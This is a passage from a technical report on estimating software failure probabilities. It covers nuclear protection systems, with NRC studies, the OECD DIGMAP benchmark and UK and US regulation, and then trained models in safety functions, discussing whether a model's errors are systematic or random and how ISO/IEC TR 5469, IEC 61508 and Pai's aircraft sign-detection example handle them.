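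Context-based models account for how different accidents exercise different parts of a program. A broken coolant pipe and a ruptured boiler tube, for example, produce different patterns of pressure and temperature. Suppose a program mishandles one large pipe break in 100 and nothing else, and large breaks make up one demand in 1,000. Its failure probability averages 0.00001 per demand but is 0.01 for a large break. An analyst who uses the average in the large-break sequence will underestimate the program's failure probability there by a factor of 1,000.

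NRC researchers have also noted concerns that ordinary fault trees miss interactions over time between the software, the hardware and the plant. Dynamic models simulate these interactions. Porthin and colleagues doubt that such models are worth the effort for a protection system, because they need even more parameters that nobody can estimate well. A shutdown system also has little left to do once it has sent its signal, so what the plant does next has little effect on it. Dynamic models seem more useful for control systems, which constantly respond to the plant.

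### Brookhaven's studies for the NRC

The US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory has studied digital systems for the NRC in a series of reports. NUREG/CR-6962 (2008) examined traditional PRA methods for digital systems, and NUREG/CR-6997 (2009) applied them to a plant's digital feedwater controller. This early work concentrated on hardware and the system as a whole, and did not treat software failures comprehensively. NUREG/CR-7044 (2013) turned to the software of protection systems. In that report, the NRC acknowledged that there was no consensus method for quantifying the reliability of digital systems.

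NUREG/CR-7234 reports an actual test. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, studied a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system runs a loop of pressurized water that passes through the reactor core for experiments, and it must signal a reactor shutdown if the loop's pressure, temperature or flow goes wrong. The test had four steps:

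1. The reactor's PRA supplied 200 combinations of equipment failures, which account for about 99% of the dangerous events that start in the loop. The failure of one pump accounts for 54%.
2. A program drew 10,000 cases at random, in proportion to their frequency. It also drew details such as the size of a leak or the speed at which a valve closes.
3. A physical simulation calculated the readings that the sensors would give in each case.
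4. A test computer sent these readings to a development system with the same software as the reactor's, and recorded when the shutdown signal came.

The researchers found no software failures. The signal came within the expected time in 9,939 cases, and seemed to come late in 45 and early in 16. The researchers traced these 61 cases to small errors in the modules that convert electrical signals to numbers and back. After they corrected for the errors, only four signals were still slightly early.

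The researchers estimated a mean failure probability of 0.0001 per demand, with a 95% upper limit of 0.0003. As with the memory chips that survived their test, the estimate depends only on the number of tests and the starting assumption. They assumed before testing that every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely, which gives a mean of 1/10,002. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, would have halved the mean.

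In an earlier run of the same 10,000 cases, the system appeared not to send the shutdown signal in one of them. The researchers repeated that case 100 times without a failure and blamed the test equipment. They may be right, but a Heisenbug could behave in the same way. The test computer and the control system were not synchronized, so the timing could vary between attempts. A timing fault that appeared in 1% of attempts at that case would have a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 repeats. Counting the event as a software failure would double the mean estimate to 0.0002.

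In the reactor's PRA, the control system contributes little to the frequency of core damage, because the plant's main protection system backs it up. Chu and colleagues conclude that fewer tests might have been enough. Starting from the PRA has the practical advantage that, before paying for tests, analysts can see how reliable the software needs to be.

### Estimating failures from development quality

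Brookhaven and Korean researchers tried a different method, a Bayesian belief network, in NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (NUREG/CR-7233, 2018). This is a diagram of variables in which each arrow represents a probabilistic influence. The network covers five phases of development, from requirements to installation. Assessors rate 125 activities as high, medium or low, and the network estimates how many defects developers introduced and removed in each phase. It then converts the remaining defects into a failure probability, using a distribution of fault sizes based on the operating experience of protection software.

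The probabilities in the network came mostly from experts, whom the researchers consulted in three rounds. These numbers are hard to get from experts because the tables can be huge. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) had already met this problem in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. If the quality of the requirements work depended directly on 12 activities with three ratings each, experts would have to consider 531,441 combinations. The NRC network reverses the arrows, so experts instead estimate how likely each rating is if the overall quality is high, medium or low, which takes only nine numbers per activity. This assumes that the activities are independent once the overall quality is known, although a team that skimps on one document may well skimp on the next.

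For a small program with medium quality throughout, the network estimates that 5.3 defects remain, with a standard deviation of 9.1. Raising one part of the work to high quality changes the estimate as follows:

| Work raised from medium to high quality | Defects remaining | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Development in the requirements phase | 5.3 | −0.04% |
| Development in the design phase | 5.2 | −2.5% |
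| Verification in the testing phase | 3.8 | −28% |
| Verification in the installation phase | 1.9 | −65% |

In the model, good requirements work hardly matters because later phases can catch the early defects. This is hard to believe, since specification mistakes were the most common primary cause in the HSE's study of control-system incidents, and testers who compare a program with its specification will not notice them. The HSE's incidents were not nuclear, but the contrast suggests that the model overestimates the chance of finding early mistakes later.

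The researchers applied the network to the Idaho control system and to a prototype Korean protection system. The NRC warns in its foreword that, because data were limited, the results may not reflect the actual quality and safety of either system. The study is therefore better evidence that the calculation can be done than that its results are accurate.

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a related method called BAHAMAS for new software with no operating record. It starts with human errors during development and estimates how often they occur, using techniques that PRA analysts already apply to plant operators. The laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation* uses a belief network to infer software failure from things an assessor can observe. The network models the errors that introduce defects and the reviews that remove them, then estimates which types of defect remain and how likely they are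 to cause a failure. Another model estimates how often the failure would affect several channels.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024) describes a hazard analysis that looks for weaknesses in highly redundant systems, and BAHAMAS works alongside it. The combination is useful during design, when engineers can still remove a shared program. When used to estimate failure probabilities, however, BAHAMAS replaces one uncertain number with several others. Error rates for operators who follow a written procedure may not apply to programmers who interpret a requirement, and BAHAMAS does not use test results that could expose the difference.

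### Six teams, one imaginary plant

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has tried to bring national practices closer together. In the mid-2010s, it completed a taxonomy that gives analysts a common way to describe how digital systems and their parts fail. But the Finnish research center VTT reported that there was still no consensus on how to model these failures. The agency therefore ran a benchmark called DIGMAP from 2017 to 2021, and published the full account in *Digital I&C PSA* (2024).

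Six organizations independently modeled a simplified plant whose protection system has four identical divisions, each with two subsystems. They all used the same hardware failure rates. For software, they agreed on a failure probability of 0.0001 for an application program and 0.00001 for the operating software of a module. Nobody had measured these figures, which the participants simply considered reasonable. The following results come from Porthin and colleagues, with their separate software and hardware contributions added up:

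| Team | Events in the model | Software failures per 100,000 demands | Hardware failures per 100,000 demands | Missing shutdown signals per 100,000 demands | Core damage per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 16 | 8 | 25 | 6.3 |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 1 | 31 | 32 | 6.7 |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 16 | 7 | 24 | 6.3 |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 16 | 38 | 54 | 7.8 |
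| UJV (Czech Republic) | 5,857 | 7 | 38 | 45 | 7.3 |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 6.3 |

The teams' estimates of the probability of a missing shutdown signal differ by a factor of only 2.3, but their estimates of the software's contribution differ by a factor of about 15. GRS got a very low figure for software because it assumed that identical programs would rarely fail together, but its high figure for hardware offsets this in the total. UJV took the agreed probability as the total for all copies of the software and divided it among them, while most other teams applied it in full to each module.

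The hardware figures from NRG and UJV are high because their calculation tool could not handle every combination of failures among 16 identical input modules, so it treated any shared failure of four or more as a failure of all 16. This produced about 33 failures per 100,000 demands from these modules alone, compared with fewer than two in VTT's more exact count. The amount of detail in the models made little difference, since those with 64 and 72 events agreed closely with KAERI's model, which had 2,664.

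Core damage frequencies varied even less, by 24%, because mechanical equipment caused most of the core damage. But the first models had differed so much on which modules could fail together that the teams adopted a common set of groups before producing these results. When they later assumed that the two subsystems in each division could never share a failure, the probability of a missing shutdown signal fell about a thousandfold. The exercise had no test or field record that could show which assumption was closer to the truth.

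A follow-up benchmark, DIGMORE, adds a second protection system of different design and a hard-wired backup. Five organizations took part, and in July 2026 Dang and colleagues expected the agency's safety committee to endorse the final report by the end of the year. VTT's *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture* describes one participant's model from December 2025. It confirms that removing the backups raises the risk significantly and that the importance of software depends heavily on the assumed failure probabilities.

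VTT also found that the beta factor, which analysts usually consider pessimistic, can be optimistic when any two failures are enough to disable a function. The beta factor covers only shared causes that disable every module in a group. Suppose a group has 16 modules and 5% of each module's failures have a shared cause. If every shared cause disables all 16 modules, there is one such event for every 20 failures of a given module. If every shared cause disables only two modules, the same 5% requires eight times as many events, and each of them disables the function.

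### The claim for Sizewell B

A minister told Parliament that the computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B covers all faults, and that a secondary system without computers covers the more frequent ones (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system explains why the primary system has a modest reliability target, which Littlewood and Strigini cite as no more than one failure in 1,000 demands.

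A simple calculation shows why that could be enough. Suppose the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000. If it alone protects against a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, the reactor would be unprotected once in 10 million years. If the fault occurs every year, the primary system would fail to protect against it about once in 1,000 years, which is far too often. But if the secondary system also fails on one demand in 1,000, independently of the primary, both would fail only about once in a million years.

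Statistical testing could support the claim for Sizewell B because demonstrating a failure probability of 0.001 per demand at 95% confidence takes only about 3,000 failure-free demands. Demonstrating 10⁻⁷ for a single system would have taken about 30 million.

British engineers have continued to use the method. At Dungeness B, they used it to support a claim of less than one failure in 100 demands for the more critical parts of a replacement data processing system. Kuball (2024), in slides from the power company EDF Energy, lists conditions for such tests that are much the same as those of the Bernoulli model, including a checker that detects every failure. The checker can be the hardest part of the test. In the Idaho test, researchers had to revise their rules for judging a late signal and repeat all 10,000 cases.

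### Software common cause failure in US and British regulation

British regulators accept a failure probability for a computer-based safety system but limit how low it can be. Guidance for their inspectors has put the best justifiable claim at one failure in 10,000 demands. Without a strong justification, an owner can claim only about one in ten. Under the British limit, a single computer-based system could not meet the Finnish requirement of one in 100,000, so the plant would need a second system of a different kind.

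The justification requires the manufacturer to show "production excellence", meaning high-quality development, and the plant's owner to arrange independent checks of the finished product. EDF Energy's *Sub-chapter 7.7* (2012) included statistical testing in its approach for the UK EPR, the design for the Hinkley Point C power station. *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), specified that the independent checks should use the final version of the software.

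The US approach depends much less on probability. Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants to assume that a common cause failure disables the digital protection system and to show that the plant can cope. If the failure would disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of performing that function or an equivalent function. In 2017, after a decade of NRC research into failure probabilities, Chu and colleagues still described the licensing of digital systems as based on deterministic engineering criteria.

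In 2023 the Commission widened this policy to let applicants use risk assessment to argue that a particular common cause failure does not need a diverse backup. They must still address the failure, and the control room still needs independent displays and manual controls for critical safety functions. The change brought the two countries closer, but as of 2026 the British system limits how low a failure probability applicants can claim, while the American system mainly restricts how they can use the estimate.

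The new US option makes the quality of the probability estimates more important. Under the old rule, an error in the software's failure probability could not lead an applicant to omit a backup, because the analysis assumed that the software failed. An applicant who now argues that the risk is low enough to omit a backup needs either a credible failure probability for the software or an analysis showing that the risk stays low even with a pessimistic value. The second approach is safer when the only evidence for a value of 0.0001 is that other analysts use it.

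### Judgment in numerical form

Critics can fairly object that many of these numbers are opinions. The DIGMAP teams chose their software probabilities by agreement, and experts supplied most of the NRC network. In a fault tree, such a value looks the same as a valve failure rate based on 1,000 years of records, and readers cannot tell from the final core damage frequency which inputs were measured.

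Littlewood and Strigini think having no numbers is worse. Builders may then argue that a system is safe enough because they followed accepted best practice, which is also a judgment but gives a reviewer nothing definite to test. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, similarly value belief networks because analysts can explore what a model's assumptions imply.

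The benchmark supports this reply. By comparing their numbers, the teams found mistakes in units and test schedules, and found that they had interpreted the same software probability in different ways. They could also vary that probability to see when it made a large difference to the results. In most of the models, software dominated the results once its failure probability reached about one in 1,000. A plant owner can then test the software against that threshold with a few thousand demands, without having to prove that the true value is one in 10,000.

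But it is harder to check whether a number is true than to check what it implies. Supporting the benchmark's value of 0.00001 for operating software with 95% confidence would take 300,000 failure-free demands, and the benchmark's assumptions about shared failures would be even harder to test. Six teams that all enter 0.0001 provide no more evidence for that value than one team does.

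## What kind of failure a trained model's error is

Each software failure described so far has a mistake behind it that someone could find. The tank's controller has a variable that is too small, and the Pentium's table has five wrong entries. A trained model, which is a program whose behavior developers fit to data instead of writing as rules, can fail without any such mistake.

Suppose a car uses a trained model to detect pedestrians in its lane. The developers collect a million camera images, and people label whether each one shows a pedestrian. The model is a neural network, a long calculation that uses several million adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image into a score between 0 and 1. Training changes the weights in many small steps, so that scores move toward 1 for images with a pedestrian and toward 0 for the rest. The developers then freeze the weights, and the car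 brakes whenever the score is above 0.5.

Good results on the training images prove little, because a network with millions of weights can fit the peculiarities of those particular images. Developers therefore set some labeled images aside as test data and never train on them. The share of wrong answers on the test data is an estimate of the generalization error, the probability of a wrong answer on a new image:

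generalization error = P(f(x) ≠ y)

Here x is the new image, f(x) is the detector's answer and y is the right answer. If the new images all contain pedestrians and show different scenes in the same proportions as real driving, this is Littlewood and Strigini's probability of failure on demand.

### One missed pedestrian

One evening the detector gives a person under a large umbrella a score of 0.41, and the car does not brake. Every chip works, and the program carries out each multiplication correctly. The developers add 500 images of people with umbrellas and train the network again, after which the same person scores 0.83. But training adjusts all the weights together, so other scores move too. On 10,000 test images of pedestrians, the result might look like this:

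| | Old detector misses | Old detector detects |
|---|---|---|
| New detector misses | 8 | 6 |
| New detector detects | 12 | 9,974 |

The new detector is better, with 14 misses instead of 20, but it misses six people whom the old one detected.

ISO and the IEC describe this problem in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. In ordinary safety software, engineers give each risk its own safeguard and keep the safeguards from interfering with each other, so they can test each one separately. With a trained model, data that developers add to reduce one risk may weaken the protection against another, and nobody can test the effect of that data separately.

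The tests of cause, cure and predictability give an odd combination of results for the missed pedestrian. Nothing has degraded, so the cause is not random in the standards' sense. If the training images contained no umbrellas, one could blame the people who chose the images. But a detector can also miss things that its data covers well, since what is in the data "is likely learned, but not always perfectly", according to TR 5469. The detector may also violate no written specification, because the training images have taken the place of one.

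This miss resembles a systematic failure in that retraining can remove it. But nobody can prove that the retrained detector will recognize everyone with an umbrella, whereas an engineer who widens the variable in the tank's controller can prove that no surge will ever overflow it.

The share of pedestrians that the detector misses may be stable enough to measure, as long as the roads, weather and camera stay similar. But usually the only way to tell whether it will miss a particular person is to run it.

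### The argument that the error is systematic

The frozen detector gives the same image a score of 0.41 every time. The miss therefore has a definite cause in the weights, and only a change to the weights removes it. IEC 61508 classes only hardware failures as random, so by its definitions the miss is a systematic failure. TR 5469 uses the IEC 61508 definition of systematic failure word for word and calls for extra attention to systematic capability when a safety function includes AI.

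Some AI researchers have borrowed methods from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the consequences. These methods assume parts with known functions and measured failure rates. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report from the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that software failures are systematic, so measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design problems behind them. On this view, the methods have the same limitation when applied to trained models, and further ones because many of the models' harms come from the behavior of the whole system.

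Khlaaf recommends methods that start from the hazards of the whole system, and a written operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the system should work. For the detector, this domain might be motorways in daylight without snow. General-purpose language models have no such description, so Khlaaf considers their risks intractable to evaluate. This is a strong point because a failure probability also requires an operational profile.

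However, "infeasible" is too strong. Statistical testing supported a failure probability for the software at Sizewell B, and nobody there had to assume that the program was nondeterministic. Khlaaf's report also includes a sample risk assessment that assigns a likelihood of between one in 1,000 and one in ten to the hazard of a language model's answers disadvantaging some groups. The point about finding design problems is more convincing, because developers can't tell from a rate of 20 misses in 10,000 that umbrellas are causing the misses.

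A bigger difficulty arises after an engineer classifies the miss as systematic. The standards then impose rigor requirements, which are mostly ways to find and remove mistakes. According to TR 5469, testing ordinary software is efficient because the structure of the problem description roughly matches the structure of the code. Most models built from data lack this match. A single image runs nearly every line of the detector's program, so a tester could reach almost full code coverage without learning how the detector handles umbrellas.

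Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, report the same difficulty from developing BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In their view, the biggest obstacle to applying ISO 26262 to such a system is the standard's principle that developers resolve every error they identify. Suppose the car must detect any pedestrian within 50 meters and locate the person to within one meter. No current system can do this with certainty, so enough testing will always turn up another violation.

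### The argument for treating the error as random

Like fast pressure surges in the tank, pedestrians with umbrellas appear at unpredictable times. Over many drives, the model will miss them at some frequency. An engineer could measure that frequency and add it to the hardware failure rates, so that one target covers both.

TR 5469 includes a version of this approach. An assessor analyzes the model and then treats it as "a normal mathematical model, but only with probabilistic behaviour". If the test data is similar enough to what the system will meet in use, the test results give an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence, rather than with certainty. The report calls it relatively novel to extend the statistical assumptions for random hardware failures and "proven in use" software to AI in this way.

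Werling and colleagues illustrate the approach with made-up figures. A car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. With the same starting assumption as in the Idaho reactor test, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

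p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, so the calculation cuts the necessary data by a factor of 100.

Like the benefit of N-version programming, that saving depends on errors being independent. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is hard for all three sensors to detect, the true probability is about ten times higher, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for studying dependence.

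Treating the detector like a hardware part can also underestimate the risk within a single encounter. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrian images, and the car needs only one correct detection in ten consecutive images. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss all ten about once in 10²⁰ encounters. But ten images taken within a third of a second show the same person under the same umbrella, and a frozen network will give them nearly the same score. In the worst case, the 1% consists entirely of people the detector misses in every image, and the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in 100.

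A second copy of the detector wouldn't help either, because it would have the same weights. Every other car of the same model has those weights too.

The measured frequency also stops applying when conditions change. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer changes. A new camera or a different season causes data drift. Its example of concept drift is a model that judges whether a worker is at a safe distance from a machine. If the machine later runs faster, the sensor readings look the same but the safe distance is longer.

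A failure rate measured on ordinary roads does not account for an attacker who deliberately chooses the inputs. Researchers have made image classifiers give badly wrong answers by putting stickers on objects. An attacker who does this has found part of the failure region, and the chance of failure then depends on how often the attacker uses it.

These objections limit how an engineer may use the number, but they don't show that it is meaningless. The miss has a systematic cause, and it has a frequency because the encounters vary, as with the overflow. The two positions conflict only over what to do next. An engineer can reasonably treat the miss as random when estimating the risk of the next encounter, but not when deciding whether a second copy would help.

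### The argument for a third category

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", classes the miss as a functional insufficiency, a hazardous limit in a specification or in performance that exists although nothing has broken. According to Werling and colleagues, the standard separates functional insufficiencies from the faults of ISO 26262 because they need different measures.

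ISO 26262 starts from a safe specification and deals with departures from it. Werling and colleagues use potholes as an example of an insufficient specification. If nobody has required the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction under ISO 26262, and the engineers will design no safeguard against it. The person under the umbrella is an example of an insufficiency of performance, because the specification is fine but the detector can't always meet it. Under ISO 21448, developers repeatedly search for such situations and improve the function, and they keep monitoring cars after the sale.

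Khlaaf makes a related complaint about AI developers who treat a system as safe once it does what its designers want. Safety engineers also have to consider what harm the intended behavior itself could cause.

Keeping two standards works well while a driver is watching. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that could, in principle, turn the steering wheel so hard that no driver could react. A limiter on the steering force prevents this, and engineers can build it to ASIL D without any camera or trained model. The car may still drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can correct that, so a rate such as one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and field tests can demonstrate it. In a Level 3 car nobody is watching, so the detector needs both the strictest protection against faults and a very low rate of misses. The developers then have to keep two sets of documents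 consistent, and nobody may take responsibility for a problem that falls between the two standards.

Werling and colleagues also find the terms misleading. Outside the car industry, functional safety already includes the safety of the intended function. And a car's failure to detect a pedestrian is hardly a flaw in the intention, since nobody intends that failure.

The third category adds a more realistic remedy rather than a new kind of failure. The definitions in IEC 61508 already cover both a wrong specification and a detector that misses people. Under the third category, developers can release a detector they know will sometimes miss people, provided they show the remaining risk is acceptable. They then need a failure probability for the detector, but Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 is vague about how to derive a target for one component from an acceptable risk for the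 whole car.

### Models that change their answers

According to TR 5469, the algorithm in an AI system is usually deterministic, even though AI systems often seem unpredictable. Language models, however, can give different answers to the same input, for two separate reasons.

One reason a language model can give different answers to the same input is sampling. The model gives every possible next word a score z, and the software that runs it draws a word at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a plant uses a language model to sort operators' notes into "urgent" and "routine", and for a note about a smell of gas the two words score 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "routine" 12% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 1.8% of the time. At 0 the software always takes the word with the highest score.

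Sampling is a design choice, and engineers can make it repeatable. A deterministic formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who saves the seed can reproduce the draw.

The other reason is rounding. In the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that many computers use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU splits long sums into groups, and the grouping can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences in the scores are tiny, but they can reverse the answer if "urgent" and "routine" are almost tied, even at a temperature of 0. In a longer text, one changed word affects every word after it.

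This resembles the race condition in the tank's controller because the outcome depends on timing that nobody records. A defective GPU can also change an answer, but then the cause is a hardware failure.

Repeating each input shows how much of a model's error is consistent. Suppose engineers submit 1,000 notes to each of two models ten times. Both give 5% wrong answers, but model A is wrong on the same 50 notes every time, whereas model B has a 10% chance of error on each of 500 notes and is always right on the rest. If a model has probability p of getting a note wrong, the error on that note splits into two parts:

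p = p² + p(1 − p)

Statisticians call p² the squared bias, which is the consistent part, and p(1 − p) the variance. Averaging over all 1,000 notes gives:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in a single run | 5% | 5% |
| Consistent part | 5% | 0.5% |
| Variable part | 0% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answers after a majority vote of three runs | 5% | 1.4% |

An ordinary accuracy test would rate the models equally. Repeating the question helps only with model B, as retrying helps with a race condition but not with the overflow. Model B also weakens the simplest argument for classing a model's errors as systematic, which is that a fixed model always repeats its errors. That argument holds for model B only if the seed and the grouping of the sums count as part of the input.

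### How the standards sort AI

TR 5469 does not choose among the three positions. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers know how to show that it is safe enough:

| Class | Do existing safety standards cover its development? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Follow those standards |
| II | Partly | Add further methods, such as extra verification |
| III | No | No suitable set of methods is known |

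One product can contain components from several classes. The ordinary program libraries that do the detector's arithmetic belong in Class I, while its trained network belongs in Class II or III. A simple linear formula whose weights an engineer has chosen or checked can be entirely Class I.

The report also grades how the system uses the AI. At the highest level, the AI makes decisions within a safety function. At the middle levels, it only helps with diagnosis or development, or affects how often the safety function has to act. At the lowest level, barriers keep it from affecting safety. This is the only level at which the report has a solution for Class III, and the only one at which a model may keep learning in service. At the other levels, the developers must freeze the model before it enters service, so that the safety tests apply to the version in use.

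The classes depend on current knowledge, so a detector could move from Class III to Class II with its weights unchanged if somebody invented a convincing way to verify it. This approach is sensible for planning, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether the known methods are good enough.

TR 5469 also describes ways to protect people from a model's errors with ordinary engineering. For example, a trained model could control the flow into the tank while the existing shutdown function still closes the valve at 2.6 bar. If the limits are too tight, the model will only copy the limiter's behavior and serve no purpose. This approach suits the tank better than the car because a pressure limit needs only a pressure sensor, while anything that checks for missed pedestrians has to detect pedestrians itself.

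ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts, is meant to set requirements on the same subject. According to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, ordinary safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop or verify safety functions. Users are meant to apply it alongside the existing safety standards. Part 3 contains examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*.

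For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. Werling and colleagues observe that this shifts attention from the program to the data and the development tools. But ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component, a step that ISO 21448 leaves vague.

### AI in the third edition of IEC 61508

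The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes, and the draft of its volume of definitions introduces terms for them. The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, the general requirements, applies to Class I software as it does to any other program. It applies to Class II only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440, and it does not extend to Class III. (The draft scope of the software volume, as Britain's standards body posted it, mentions Classes II and III in a broken sentence that could mean either inclusion or exclusion.)

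A note in the draft of Part 1 allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer that runs a Class III pedestrian detector. The SIL would cover the computer's failures, such as broken circuits, but would not measure or limit how many people the detector misses.

Genorma's catalogue lists the clarified scope for AI among the edition's main changes. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. Two days later, the catalogue showed no result and still listed the edition as in development.

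The draft of Part 1 still does not quantify systematic failures, but its introduction allows a developer who meets every requirement to claim that the safety function achieves its numerical target. Under TS 22440, a developer could make the same claim for a Class II model. The claim is unproven even for ordinary software, and it is harder to justify for trained models, because a rigorous development process can at least find mistakes like the overflow.

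## Attaching failure rates to trained models

Engineers who treat a trained model's errors as random, at least for a calculation, need a failure rate for the model. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives one for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the scene ahead, and a neural network checks each image for the sign. Fault trees for aircraft usually contain only hardware failures, but Pai also includes the network's failures to detect the sign.

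### From a safety limit to a limit per image

Pilots also look for the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, and the system may fail up to once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis set a limit of 0.0004 failures per flight from signs the network misses. Pai halves this limit because an average flight passes two signs. The new limit is 0.0002 per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

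The network gets 12 images of each sign before the pilot has to brake. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so seven misses cause a failure. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, then:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai requires a slightly better network, with p at most 0.1. At p = 0.1, the formula gives 0.00005, so a network that misses one image in ten could be used in a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

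The developers also need evidence that the network will do about as well on new images as on the ones they have. The difference between the two error rates is called the generalization gap. Pai limits it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of images. With n independent samples, the chance of a gap larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and the chance to 0.001:

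n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The inequality covers every distribution, so it overestimates the number of samples needed. Pai suggests using the normal approximation instead, which would reduce the number to about 6,800.

### Twelve images of one sign

Like the ten images of one pedestrian, these 12 show nearly the same scene, so the network's misses tend to come together. The effect on the system can be enormous, even if the network always misses 10% of images:

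| How the misses are spread | Missed signs | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across all images | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| One sign in 1,000 missed in every image, other misses independent | 0.001 | 5 times |
| One sign in ten missed in every image, no other misses | 0.1 | 500 times |

The last figure is about 2,000 times worse than the first. A test that counts only missed images can't tell the three networks apart.

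Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that the formula is meant for setting requirements, not verifying them, and that developers must test the finished system on realistic sequences. This reply is sound, but it leaves the limit per image with little use. A network can meet the 10% limit and still miss one sign in ten, while a network that misses every third image of every sign far exceeds the limit but never misses a sign.

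Testers can check the original limit directly. By the rule of 3/p, 15,000 signs without a miss would support it with 95% confidence, no matter how the misses cluster within each sequence. That is fewer than the 26,393 independent samples, each of which would need its own scene. The derivation therefore reduces testing here only if the developers use the normal approximation, and even then it does not measure the clustering. Its main use is to give developers a target for training the network before the rest of the system exists. The direct test is hard to pass, because even a system that misses only one sign in 20,000 has a 53% chance of missing at least one in 15,000.

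Clustering matters even more when a hazard requires a long run of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car's tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. The risk comes almost entirely from whatever makes misses cluster, such as glare.

### New conditions and new versions

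A measured miss rate describes one network under the conditions of the test. Suppose snow covers part of one sign in 1,000, and the network misses every such sign. The system's miss rate is then five times the limit, but a test with only summer images will not reveal this, however many images it includes.

When conditions change, an assessor may be able to reuse part of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failing and now faces summer. The claim to be supported is that the car fails in fewer than one driving scenario in 1,000. The assessor is 80% sure beforehand that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence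 in the claim is 84.4%. Adding a record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, so the winter record replaces about 120 summer scenarios.

The 90% figure is the weak point because it rests on a fall in difficult scenarios, such as rain and darkness, from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer. That fall reduces failures only if the car fails mainly in scenarios the assessor recognizes as difficult. A network that misses people in pale summer clothes would fail more often in summer.

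Retraining is a harder case. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), it is probably infeasible to reuse data from earlier versions of a machine learning model, because nobody can explain the models well enough. An assessor also can't assume that retraining added no new errors, as the six newly missed pedestrians showed.

Even counting failures in service can be difficult. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that can override a car's planned path. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented one, so analysts must simulate what the car would otherwise have done. Salako and Muhammad also find that failure logs that don't separate false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic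 claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Errors shared between models

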